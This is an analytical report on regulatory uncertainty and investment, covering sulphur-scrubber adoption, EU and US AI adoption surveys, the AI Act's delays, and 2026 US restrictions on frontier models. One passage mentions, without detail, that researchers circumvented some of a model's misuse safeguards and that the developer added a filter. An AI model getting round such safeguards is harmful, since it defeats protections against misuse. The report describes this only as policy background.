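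Florida, Minnesota and Texas went to court, arguing that too little of their pollution reached other states to justify including them in the rule. In December 2008 the court excused Minnesota but kept Florida and Texas under it. For more than three years, plants in these three states had been less likely than others to face the rule.

In *Waiting on the Courts*, Dorsey (2017) used a difference-in-differences comparison to study how power plants responded to a pollution rule that could be struck down. A plant could install a scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide from exhaust gases but costs a lot and is of little use without the rule. It could also buy lower-sulphur coal or more permits, and stop buying them at any time.

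Among generating units that had no scrubber in 2004, those in the three states were 12 percentage points less likely to have one by 2009 than those in other states covered by the rule. Weak evidence suggests that their owners bought lower-sulphur coal instead. *Waiting or Acting* also found tentative evidence that companies substitute raw materials more often under uncertainty. The published version of the research, *Waiting for the Courts* (2019), reports that plants facing more uncertainty cut pollution by 13% less on average.

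Many of them caught up after the ruling. In 2010, units in Florida and Texas became more likely than others to install scrubbers. That timing fits the ruling, because a scrubber takes one to two years to install. None of the nine Minnesota units without scrubbers got one in 2010 or 2011.

The scrubber result is based on only 54 units in the three states, but Dorsey found no sign that their owners had always been slower to act, as plants there had responded to an earlier acid rain programme much as others did. The gap in pollution cuts also appeared among companies that ran plants both in the three states and elsewhere under the rule, so differences in management are unlikely to explain it.

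It is harder to tell whether plant owners were waiting for the rule to be settled or hoping for a more lenient one. Uncertainty about the rule lowered the expected return on the investment and also made it riskier, as in Fabrizio's study of renewable energy.

In Texas, the effect was much weaker at plants whose prices a regulator set to cover their costs. Their shortfall in pollution cuts was about 70% smaller than at plants selling power at market prices. Regulated utilities can often recover the cost of a scrubber from their customers, so they lose less if it turns out to be unnecessary. They therefore have less reason to delay, whether to wait for certainty or in the hope of a lighter rule.

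The cost of the delay is uncertain too. Dorsey estimated the extra cost of complying at $386 million in the January 2017 version of the paper, $252 million in the April version and $124 million in the published version. In the April version, plants in Florida and Texas spent $333 million more on permits, though this figure does not subtract what those plants gained by paying for their scrubbers later. Waiting saved Minnesota's plants $81 million on scrubbers they would not have needed.

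The two studies seem to disagree about whether certainty leads owners to install controls because they compare doubt with different things. Dorsey found that plants more confident the rule would apply installed more scrubbers than plants in doubt. Gowrisankaran and colleagues compared doubt with learning early whether the rule would apply, with either answer possible, and found that the number of controls hardly changed. Both results fit the view that certainty speeds adoption when owners are certain the rule will be enforced.

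### Strictness, flexibility and patents

The two rules also differed in how much choice they gave owners. Under the Clean Air Interstate Rule, a plant could keep running without a scrubber by buying permits. The mercury standards had no permit market, so most owners of plants without controls had to install them or close the plants. Researchers at the OECD call this freedom to choose how to comply "flexibility", and have tried to separate its effect from that of stringency.

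Haščič, Johnstone and Kalamova (2009), in *Environmental Policy Flexibility, Search and Innovation*, used a World Economic Forum survey in which business executives rated their country's environmental rules from 1 to 7 for stringency and, separately, for how many options the rules gave firms. The researchers compared the average scores in 73 countries from 2001 to 2003 with the number of patent applications for controlling air pollution, water pollution and waste. They counted only inventions with patent applications in more than one country.

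| | Extra patents a year for a one-point higher score | Typical variation in scores (standard deviation) | Extra patents a year for a typical variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stringency | 1.5 | 1.31 points | 2.0 |
| Flexibility | 3.9 | 0.61 points | 2.4 |

For comparison, the model implies that an average country would produce about four of these patents a year. For differences of a typical size, flexibility and stringency have similar effects, and their margins of error overlap almost entirely. A one-point difference in flexibility appears to matter more than twice as much as a one-point difference in stringency, but executives' scores for flexibility varied much less, so a one-point difference in flexibility is unusually large.

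The scores are also hard to separate because countries with strict rules tended to have flexible ones too (the correlation was 0.80). Exceptions included Germany, which had the strictest rules but ranked twelfth for flexibility, and Singapore, which ranked first for flexibility but had less strict rules.

Haščič and colleagues acknowledge that executives' perceptions are an imperfect measure. The stringency question asked executives to compare their own country with most others, which few are in a position to do. Among the 40 countries with listed scores, Tunisia ranked second for flexibility, ahead of Finland and the United States. Executives may have judged the rules by what they expected from their government, or by how easily their own firm could comply. Executives whose firms already have clean technology may rate a strict rule as flexible, in which case innovation would be raising the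 flexibility score instead of resulting from flexibility.

*Measuring Environmental Regulatory Stringency*, an OECD paper, identifies a country's mix of industries as one of four basic obstacles to measuring how strict its rules are. Executives in a country full of steelworks are likely to rate the same pollution limits as stricter than executives in a country full of banks. *Environmental policy stringency and technological innovation* found more environmental patents where rules were stricter, across 77 countries from 2001 to 2007, but it relied on the same survey of executives.

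Pollution limits create customers for anyone who invents a better filter, so we would expect them to lead to more filter patents. Even if the evidence consistently showed this, we still wouldn't know how strict rules affect the adoption of a technology they burden.

The OECD researchers also consider predictability important, but Haščič and colleagues did not include it in their calculation. Johnstone and Haščič (2012), in *Environmental Policy Design for Technological Innovation and Economic Growth*, define it as how certain and credible a policy's signal is. They compared how the size and volatility of government research budgets affect patents. But a volatile budget is more like an uncertain subsidy than an uncertain pollution limit, so we can't compare this result with the figures for stringency and flexibility to determine which of the three matters most.

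## Businesses deciding whether to use AI

Legal uncertainty probably delays most uses of AI less than it delays pollution controls, because a business can often rent AI by the month and cancel. The delay is probably longer when a business would use AI for hiring, lending or medical decisions, because it may have to reorganise its work around the system and could be sued over those decisions.

### The reasons firms give

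Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, surveys firms with at least 10 employees about their use of AI. Its *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) reports that the share of these firms using AI rose from 8.1% in 2023 to 20% in 2025. Eurostat also asked firms that had considered AI why they didn't use it, and they could give more than one reason.

| Reason for not using AI, 2025 | Share of firms that had considered AI but didn't use it | Share of all firms with 50 to 249 employees | Share of all firms with 250 or more employees |
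|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | 70.3% | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 53.6% | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Data protection and privacy | 52.7% | 8.0% | 9.3% |
| Cost | 38.4% | 5.7% | 5.5% |
| AI not useful to the firm | 17.8% | 2.1% | 1.6% |

The cost figure in the first column comes from AI World's *The real obstacle to AI in European businesses is not the technology* (2026), and the figures by size come from Markeviciute's *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (2026). The rest of the first column comes from *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, published by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry.

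The percentages in the first column are large partly because they describe a small group. Only 11.1% of firms had considered AI and not adopted it, so those that cited unclear legal consequences were about 6% of all firms. If legal doubt alone had stopped all of them, removing it would have raised AI use from 20% to 26%.

The real gain would probably be smaller. Since 70.3% of the group lacked expertise, at most 29.7%, or 3.3% of all firms, could have cited legal doubt without also citing a lack of expertise. The others would still have needed someone to install and run the system, even if the law had been clear.

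But about 69% of firms neither used AI nor had considered it, and Eurostat didn't ask them why. Some may have ruled it out because of the law.

### What stated reasons can prove

Firms could not choose overly strict rules as a reason in the survey. A firm put off by the paperwork might have chosen cost, data protection or unclear legal consequences instead, so the survey can't show whether uncertainty about the law or the burden of complying with it discourages firms more. The questionnaire's example of a legal consequence is liability for damage caused by AI, which a firm might worry about even without an EU AI law.

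Firms may also name problems that don't stop them for long. Markeviciute reports that medium-sized firms in Denmark were the most likely in the EU to cite a lack of expertise, yet Denmark has the highest share of firms using AI, at 42%. Firms that look closely at AI probably notice more obstacles, and many adopt it anyway.

In Bulgaria, only 8.6% of firms used AI in 2025. Of the Bulgarian firms that had considered AI but not adopted it, 50.3% cited legal doubt, slightly below the EU average. Legal doubt is therefore unlikely to explain why Bulgaria is behind. It could still be slowing adoption across the EU, because much of the relevant law is the same in every member state.

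The European Central Bank surveyed about 6,000 euro area firms in 2025. About 70% used AI to some extent, but only 7% called their use significant, according to Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026). Firms that used little or no AI most often cited a lack of skills, followed by concerns about privacy, ethics and compatibility with existing systems.

The bank also ran an experiment within the survey. About 80% of firms underestimated how many of their competitors used AI. When researchers told a random selection of firms about competitors' past investments, those firms raised their own planned AI investment by nearly 2 percentage points. Because the selection was random, this is better evidence of a cause than a list of reasons. It also points to a cause that firms could not have reported, since they didn't know their estimates were wrong.

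### Managers who read about AI rules

*How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019) used a similar method to study the effect of regulation. The researchers surveyed 1,245 American managers in health care, retail and transport, all at businesses with at least 50 employees, and randomly divided them into five groups. A control group read about challenges such as bias and privacy, with no mention of the law. The other four groups each read about a different kind of rule. The managers then said how many business processes they would use AI for in the following year, and the average was 3.4.

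| What the managers read about | Change in planned uses of AI, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a proposed general law on AI | Down 0.55, or 16% |
| The approach of their own industry's regulator | A smaller fall, not statistically significant |
| Existing law, such as negligence and civil rights law | Down by somewhat more than for the general law |
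| California's new data privacy law | Down, but significant only after adjusting for a full set of differences between managers and firms |

The result for existing law is the most interesting because the researchers only reminded managers of duties they already had. Lee and colleagues think the managers were unsure how old laws apply to AI. But the researchers also warned them that a company using AI in hiring could be liable for its decisions. Some managers may have forgotten that risk, so the fall could reflect the burden of the law as well as uncertainty about it.

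Reading about regulation reduced planned AI use mainly at firms with revenue below $10 million. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would have covered only firms with receipts of at least $50 million or personal data on more than a million consumers, so most of the small firms would have been exempt. At least some of their managers may have been reacting to a burden they would never have faced. Telling small firms plainly that a law doesn't apply to them might help them as much as relaxing it.

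Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* suggests that clearer rules for each industry could encourage firms to adopt AI. The smaller effect of the industry rules gives this some support, but those rules also differed in strictness. Transport managers read that their regulator wanted to remove unnecessary barriers, while health care managers read that the FDA planned to examine AI products before firms could sell them. A hospital that uses AI to schedule nurses wouldn't need that approval, so some managers may have ignored the rule because it had little to do with their plans.

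The experiment measured what managers intended to do, not what they did, and the survey took them about seven minutes on average. Those who read about regulation didn't set significantly smaller AI budgets. They shifted money from staff training and buying AI software to planning, which suggests some wanted to think before going ahead.

*Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) is a later version of the same research. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025), a newer experiment on 2,000 British and American managers, addresses a different question, whether middle managers block AI adoption. The findings on regulation therefore rest on a single survey from 2019, three years before ChatGPT.

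A better survey would tell one group of managers that an AI tool will need a $20,000 audit, and a second group that it has an even chance of needing no audit or a $40,000 one. The expected cost is the same for both groups, so comparing their answers would isolate the effect of certainty. Comparing the first group with a third, told that the audit will cost $10,000, would show the effect of leniency.

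### AI projects that organisations drop

Adoption surveys provide little information about projects that organisations started and then abandoned. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) reviewed research on why organisations abandon AI systems or decide not to build them. They then looked for the same reasons in 91 cases from a public database of AI controversies and 17 cases from a survey of people who work on AI.

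| Factor | Public cases (91) | Survey cases (17) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or protest from outside or inside the organisation | 45 | 8 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 37 | 1 |
| Technical problems during development | 23 | 14 |
| Organisational problems, such as changing priorities | 10 | 9 |
| Lack of money, skills or computing power | 4 | 9 |

The two sets of cases differ mainly because of how the researchers found them. The public database lists systems that have caused controversy, and organisations had already deployed 85% of the abandoned ones. Such systems are much more likely to attract lawyers and regulators. The survey cases were mostly ordinary projects that failed earlier, often because the data were poor or the system didn't work well enough.

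The one survey case with a legal concern, a tool to support software engineers, also had problems in all five other categories. That suggests the law rarely stops ordinary projects by itself, but the survey includes only 12 projects that organisations abandoned and five that continued although the respondent thought they should have stopped. It would also miss ideas that a company's lawyers rejected before anyone started work.

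Chappidi and Singh list a lack of regulatory guidance separately from the burden of complying with AI law, but their totals combine the two. Dropping a project also doesn't always mean giving up on AI. In three of the survey cases, the organisation found it cheaper or easier to buy a system than to build one.

### The EU's duties for high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. Apart from its rules for makers of general-purpose models, most of its requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. These include software that screens job applicants, monitors workers' performance or decides who gets a loan, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices.

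The company that develops a high-risk system has the heaviest duties. It has to manage the system's risks, check its training data for bias, document how it works, and design it so that people can oversee it. Before selling the system, the company must also assess whether the system meets the law's requirements.

A business that only uses the system has to follow the developer's instructions, assign someone competent to oversee it, and keep the system's automatic records for at least six months. It also has to tell employees if it uses the system on them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two.

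Most everyday uses of AI fall outside these duties. A company whose staff use ChatGPT to write advertisements should warn them that it can produce false information, according to European Commission guidance quoted by the AI Council at BCCI. The Act doesn't list failure to warn them among the offences that carry the fines above.

It can still be hard to tell which uses are high-risk. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but software that only puts their CVs into a standard format may be exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. The Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for publishing guidance on this distinction.

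Developers were also unsure how to comply. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues describe three levels of detail in the Act's requirements: the law states a general duty, a technical standard explains what the duty means for a type of system, and the developer turns the standard into software and tests. For example, the law requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a standard could explain how to measure accuracy and record the results.

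The standards are voluntary, but regulators will presume that companies following officially approved ones have met the matching legal requirements. The European standards bodies hadn't finished them in time, so developers had to choose their own tests and hope that regulators would accept them. Their customers had no simple way to check whether a product complied.

Firms are using AI to manage their staff despite this doubt. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports that 42% of small and mid-sized EU firms surveyed used AI or other automated management tools. Of those, 36% used them to monitor performance and productivity, which may count as high-risk if the tool uses AI to evaluate individual workers. But most firms called their use limited and experimental, so the survey doesn't show that they were willing to make large commitments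 before the rules were settled.

### Postponing the duties

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them until the standards or other guidance were ready, up to a final deadline. The European Parliament and national governments chose fixed dates instead. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, a delay of 16 months. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

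The postponement made the law more lenient by giving developers and users more time without the high-risk duties. It was part of a package meant to cut firms' compliance burden by 25%, according to The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up*. The delay may also make the law clearer if the standards are ready before the duties apply.

However, the postponement made the law less stable. The Parliament approved the postponement on 16 June 2026 and national governments did so on 29 June, but the AI Council at BCCI reported that it was still not in force on 22 July, 11 days before the original deadline. A company that took the original date seriously had to pay for compliance while the date was still in doubt. Firms have also learned that the EU may move a deadline if the standards are late, so they have less reason to believe the new dates.

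The fixed dates are easier to plan around than the Commission's original proposal, under which firms wouldn't have known when the duties would start. But fixed dates could bring back the original problem, because the duties will apply in December 2027 even if some standards are still missing.

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause and complained that EU rules were unclear and overlapping. Their complaint was reasonable. Suppose a developer spends €300,000 on tests and documents, and a standard published a year later requires different ones. The developer may have to spend much of that money again, so it would do better to wait for the standard. But a pause would have saved these companies money even if the rules had been clear, so their request doesn't show that they mainly wanted clarity.

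Companies that had already prepared have the opposite complaint. If one maker of recruitment software spent €300,000 to comply by August 2026 and its rival spent nothing, the rival can charge lower prices until the duties apply. The company that prepared might win some cautious customers, but it has good reason to delay its preparations next time.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies, suggests that governments can use the expectation of regulation to get companies to build their expertise. Repeated postponements would weaken that expectation.

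The worked example suggests that a short postponement of the strict rule should mostly encourage uses of AI that a firm can stop without losing much money. Under the strict rule, the firm's project costs 100 and is worth only 80. If the rule starts a year late, the project pays 16 in the first year and is worth about 87, so the firm still doesn't invest. The delay would have to last just over three years to change its decision. But a firm that rents software by the month can use it until the strict rule applies and then cancel.

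The new timetable could also help researchers measure the effect of clarity. If the standards come out well before December 2027, firms will learn what the duties require before the duties apply. Researchers could then check whether purchases of recruitment software rise faster than purchases of marketing software, which is mostly not high-risk. A faster rise would suggest that clarity matters, unless the standards turn out more lenient than firms had feared.

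### Colorado's AI law

Colorado passed a similar law in May 2024. It required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Businesses using such AI would have had to assess its effects every year, though many with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from the assessments. Governor Jared Polis signed the law but urged legislators to revise it before it took effect.

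The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators couldn't agree on changes and postponed it to 30 June 2026. In May 2026, they replaced it with a narrower law due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the yearly assessments and the general duty of care. It mainly requires businesses to tell people when an automated system plays a significant part in a decision about them, and to explain decisions that go against them.

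Each change to Colorado's AI law made it more lenient but gave businesses less reason to trust the next deadline. A bank that had started its assessment in 2025 would have been preparing for a duty that never applied. President Trump's order against state AI laws criticised Colorado's by name, which added to doubt about whether any version would survive.

If the original law had taken effect and lasted, researchers could have compared businesses just above and below 50 employees, as Aghion and colleagues did in France. Because it never applied, they can only use Colorado to study how businesses respond to the prospect of a strict law. Any business that held back from using AI before May 2026 could have been worried about the expected burden, unsure whether the law would survive, or both.

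### AI sandboxes

The AI Act requires every EU country to provide access to an AI sandbox. Companies that follow the regulator's guidance in good faith don't face fines under the Act for their work in the sandbox, but they remain liable for any damage they cause. The EU has postponed the deadline for setting up the sandboxes from August 2026 to August 2027, four months before the first high-risk duties apply. Judging by the pace of the UK's fintech sandbox, a company that enters a new sandbox in August 2027 may not finish testing before those duties apply.

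Spain started early, choosing 12 high-risk systems for a trial in 2025. That December it published 16 guides to complying with the Act, based on the trial. The guides can help companies that didn't take part, but they aren't binding and can't replace the EU's standards. The trial produced clearer guidance, but this doesn't show whether more businesses adopted AI.

Utah has used a similar scheme to relax its rules. Under an agreement announced in January 2026, Doctronic can use AI to renew some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one, after doctors have checked the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Clearer rules alone would not have allowed this, because the state normally requires a licensed professional to make the decision. A Spanish company that is allowed to sell its software but doesn't know how to test it, however, may only need guidance.

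## Government rules for frontier AI developers

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, are more exposed to rule changes than customers, who can cancel a subscription. Developers spend heavily on training a model that a rival may overtake within months. In 2026 the US government had few binding rules for these developers, yet in June it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models and persuaded OpenAI to delay its own. These events offer some evidence of how light but unpredictable regulation affects developers.

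### The order of 2 June

On the first day of his second term, President Trump revoked a Biden administration rule requiring AI developers to share their safety tests with officials. By spring 2026, the newest models had become so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that some officials wanted to examine them before release. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the White House invited AI companies' leaders to watch Trump sign an order on voluntary reviews, then canceled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had phoned that morning to object.

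Sacks objected to voluntary reviews partly because he feared that a lenient rule might become stricter. He worried that the reviews would become a licensing system in practice and that a later administration could easily make them mandatory, according to a Politico report cited in Fortune (2026).

On 2 June, Trump signed a revised order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It calls for a framework that lets developers ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give officials access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models count.

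The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Limits of 14, 30 and 90 days are equally clear, so these officials were seeking a more lenient rule. They had good reason to, since developers released six models in one recent three-month period, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein. If all six had needed the longest possible review, the government would have been testing about six models at a time under the 90-day limit and about two under the 30-day limit.

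### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic disables both for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners |
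| 30 June | The government lifts the restrictions on both Anthropic models |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter arrived at 5:21pm on 12 June and didn't give details of the security concern. The ban on access covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for all customers. Its older models stayed available.

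The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic argues in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the researchers had obtained nothing dangerous, because several weaker models could find the same software flaws. The company still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, so some of the burden continued after the restrictions ended.

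The directive may have been less of a surprise than the letter suggests. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said officials first asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 off the market and used export controls only when it refused (Nolan, 2026, *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*).

The order of 2 June did not protect Anthropic, because although it stated that its section on frontier models did not authorise mandatory licensing, it left agencies' other legal powers in place. The Commerce Department based its directive on export-control law, which Congress had not designed for AI models that anyone can use over the internet. Legal experts told Fortune they doubted that the directive would have survived a court challenge, but the government lifted the restrictions before any court could rule.

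To end the restrictions, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). According to Noqta (2026), the official letter warned that controls could return if "circumstances change".

OpenAI's case was milder. The US government asked the company to restrict a model before its launch, which Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls the first such request to an American AI company. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving access customer by customer and that the first group would have 20 partners. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had agreed because this seemed the best route to a wider release, but that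 such a process should not become the "long-term default".

When OpenAI announced the public launch, a White House official denied that the government had cleared it, saying "No such permission is required or granted" (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). The statement accurately described the 2 June order, but given the previous month's events, a developer would have been unwise to rely on it.

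### The developers' complaints

According to Constantin's *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (2026), executives at frontier AI companies told Politico that this improvised approach was more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which covers the same Politico report, describes some in the industry as yearning for Biden-style regulation. Smith told Fortune, "Without rules, businesses can't plan."

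The executives' complaint doesn't show that clarity matters more than leniency, because they weren't choosing between a strict, clear rule and a lenient, unclear one. The Biden-era requirement to share safety tests was both clearer and much less strict than the June directive, so an executive who cared only about leniency would also have preferred it.

Smith's interview is better evidence, because he accepted that rules would impose a burden. He said frontier models need assessment before release and that the government was right to act on what it knew about Fable 5. He complained that the government had only one legal tool and had published no complete rules. Still, Microsoft sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so it has its own interest in a reliable supply.

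Other parts of the industry were happier. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* found venture capitalists and AI founders in San Francisco celebrating the White House's hands-off approach in October. The government had not restricted their products in June, and many start-ups build on other companies' models instead of training their own. These founders and investors may have seen the government's leniency without experiencing much of the regulatory uncertainty.

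The leading developers also had reason to doubt that the government would treat them equally. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report critics' warnings that a system without published criteria or a right of appeal invites discrimination. Anthropic was already in dispute with the Defense Department, which had labelled it a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes companies having to navigate "personalities and broader politics as much as policy". African firms faced a similar problem when licence waits varied widely between firms.

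### Why June doesn't isolate doubt

No customer could use Fable 5 for the 18 days from 12 to 30 June, which is about as strict as a rule can be. Suppose a developer earns most of a model's revenue in the four months before rivals overtake it. Losing 18 of those 120 days would cost the developer about 15% of that revenue, even if it had known the dates a year ahead. Anthropic's losses in June therefore can't show how much harm the uncertainty did.

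The written framework could have delayed a model for longer than OpenAI's limited preview, which lasted 13 days. The June order allows up to 30 days of government access before even trusted partners get a model. But a developer can plan for a 30-day review and do its own testing at the same time. A delay before launch also harms the developer less than a sudden withdrawal, which disrupts customers who have already built the model into their work.

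Customers' reactions matter most for adoption. After the shutdown, a British lawmaker said hospitals and researchers had lost crucial technology overnight, and politicians across Europe called for less reliance on American AI. Smith thought foreign customers would need "certainty of supply, continuity of supply" before they bought. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that large companies might hesitate to deploy the latest models if they couldn't tell whether doing so would expose them to significant risks.

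Senate Democrats blamed the administration's lack of clarity for American companies' growing use of Chinese models, according to Gioino (2026). But those models are also cheaper, which alone could explain the switch. Companies that switch to Chinese models are still adopting AI, so unclear rules could hurt American developers without slowing adoption much.

The weeks after 1 July offer a better test. Fable 5 was back on sale, but the government had threatened to restore the restrictions if circumstances changed. Researchers with sales records could compare Anthropic's growth in those weeks with that of similar developers. Slower growth at Anthropic would suggest that customers feared another shutdown, although the new filter could also have deterred some of them. If customers had come to expect sudden restrictions on every American developer, the comparison would understate the effect of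 that fear.

### Record investment after the restrictions

Investors continued to back Anthropic after the restrictions. In November 2026 it raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the shares closed their first day up 17%, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. The offer price implied a value of about $1.5 trillion. In May, before the restrictions, private investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Excluding the money raised in the offering, its value at the offer price was almost half again as high as in May.

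The worked example helps explain how strong demand can outweigh both clarity and leniency. The firm waits when its project costs 100 and will pay either 16 a year under the lenient rule or 8 under the strict one. If stronger demand raised both payments by about 15%, the firm would invest at once, even though it would still lose money under the strict rule. If demand raised them by 25% or more, the project would at least break even under either rule, so the firm would invest regardless of which it expected.

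Stronger demand does much less to offset the threat of a permanent ban, because a firm earns nothing from customers it can't serve. Suppose the project is equally likely to earn 16 a year under the light rule or nothing under a ban. The 16 would have to rise to 120 before the firm would invest without waiting. Investors who bought Anthropic's shares in November presumably thought a lasting ban was unlikely, and the government's reversal after 18 days gave them a reason to think so.

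Competition also discourages frontier developers from waiting. In Stokey's theory, a firm delays only if the opportunity will probably still be there later, and a developer that pauses for a year may lose its customers to a rival.

The share sale shows that doubt and the June restrictions weren't enough to stop investment in a company with rapidly growing demand. They may still have had an effect, since investors might have paid more if the rules had been clear. Buying a share of future profits is also different from using AI. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, researchers can see how the price moves on days when the government changes or clarifies the rules.

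### Written rules in California, New York and the EU

Developers had some written rules in 2026, mostly from US states and the EU. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that states which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. It must also publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. The developer doesn't need the state's approval to release a model.

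New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's. The ban was probably the bill's strictest and vaguest part, so removing it made the law both clearer and more lenient. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

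The EU demands more. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to document them, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations belongs in this group, a threshold one tenth of California's. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict or recall a model.

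A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. For example, the Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", while the code sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, complaining that the code created "legal uncertainties" and went beyond the Act. Its refusal therefore doesn't show whether the company cared more about the rules' clarity or their strictness.

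| | Clarity | Stability | Stringency |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | High: thresholds and deadlines are in the law | Moderate: a statute, but under threat from federal action | Low: publish and report |
| New York's RAISE Act | High, for the same reason | Moderate, with the same threat | Low, with a shorter reporting deadline |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Moderate: broad duties, with a detailed code | Fairly high, though the EU has postponed other parts of the Act | High: reduce serious risks, with a possible recall |
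| White House Accord | Low until officials set the minimum standards | Low: voluntary commitments | Moderate: outside audits |
| The June 2026 directive | Low: no published criteria | Very low: imposed and lifted within 18 days | Extreme while it lasted |

The EU's power to recall a model suggests how the June shutdown might have worked under clearer rules. The AI Act specifies when the Commission can investigate a developer and gives the developer a right to be heard. A developer could still lose its best model, but it would better understand the reasons for the decision and how to challenge it.

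Developers have released new models under all these written rules, but they might have released them sooner without the rules. We can't easily check this by comparing them with similar companies that aren't subject to the rules, because nearly every leading Western developer sells in both California and the EU.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. In early December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards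 for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The Accord's deadlines make it easier to plan around than the June interventions, but a company has to hire its auditor a month before the standards are due. If it designs its controls in December and the January standards differ, it may have to pay to redesign them. Makers of high-risk AI systems in the EU faced the same problem when the technical standards were late.

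It's also unclear how voluntary the Accord is. A company can legally decline to take part, but Anthropic's refusal to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily led to a binding order. Developers may treat the commitments as compulsory under this administration but not know what the next one will do. Gold (2026), in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, reported three days after the signing that industry leaders were already preparing for a Democratic-controlled Congress.

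The framework for testing models has a different weakness, which is that the White House finished it by early August but reportedly decided to keep it confidential. Rocco's *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House* describes a letter from 28 organisations asking for its release. The leading developers may know what it contains, since the government designed it with them in mind and met them to discuss it. But a hospital choosing between two models and a new company hoping to train one don't know what it contains.

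### The order against state laws

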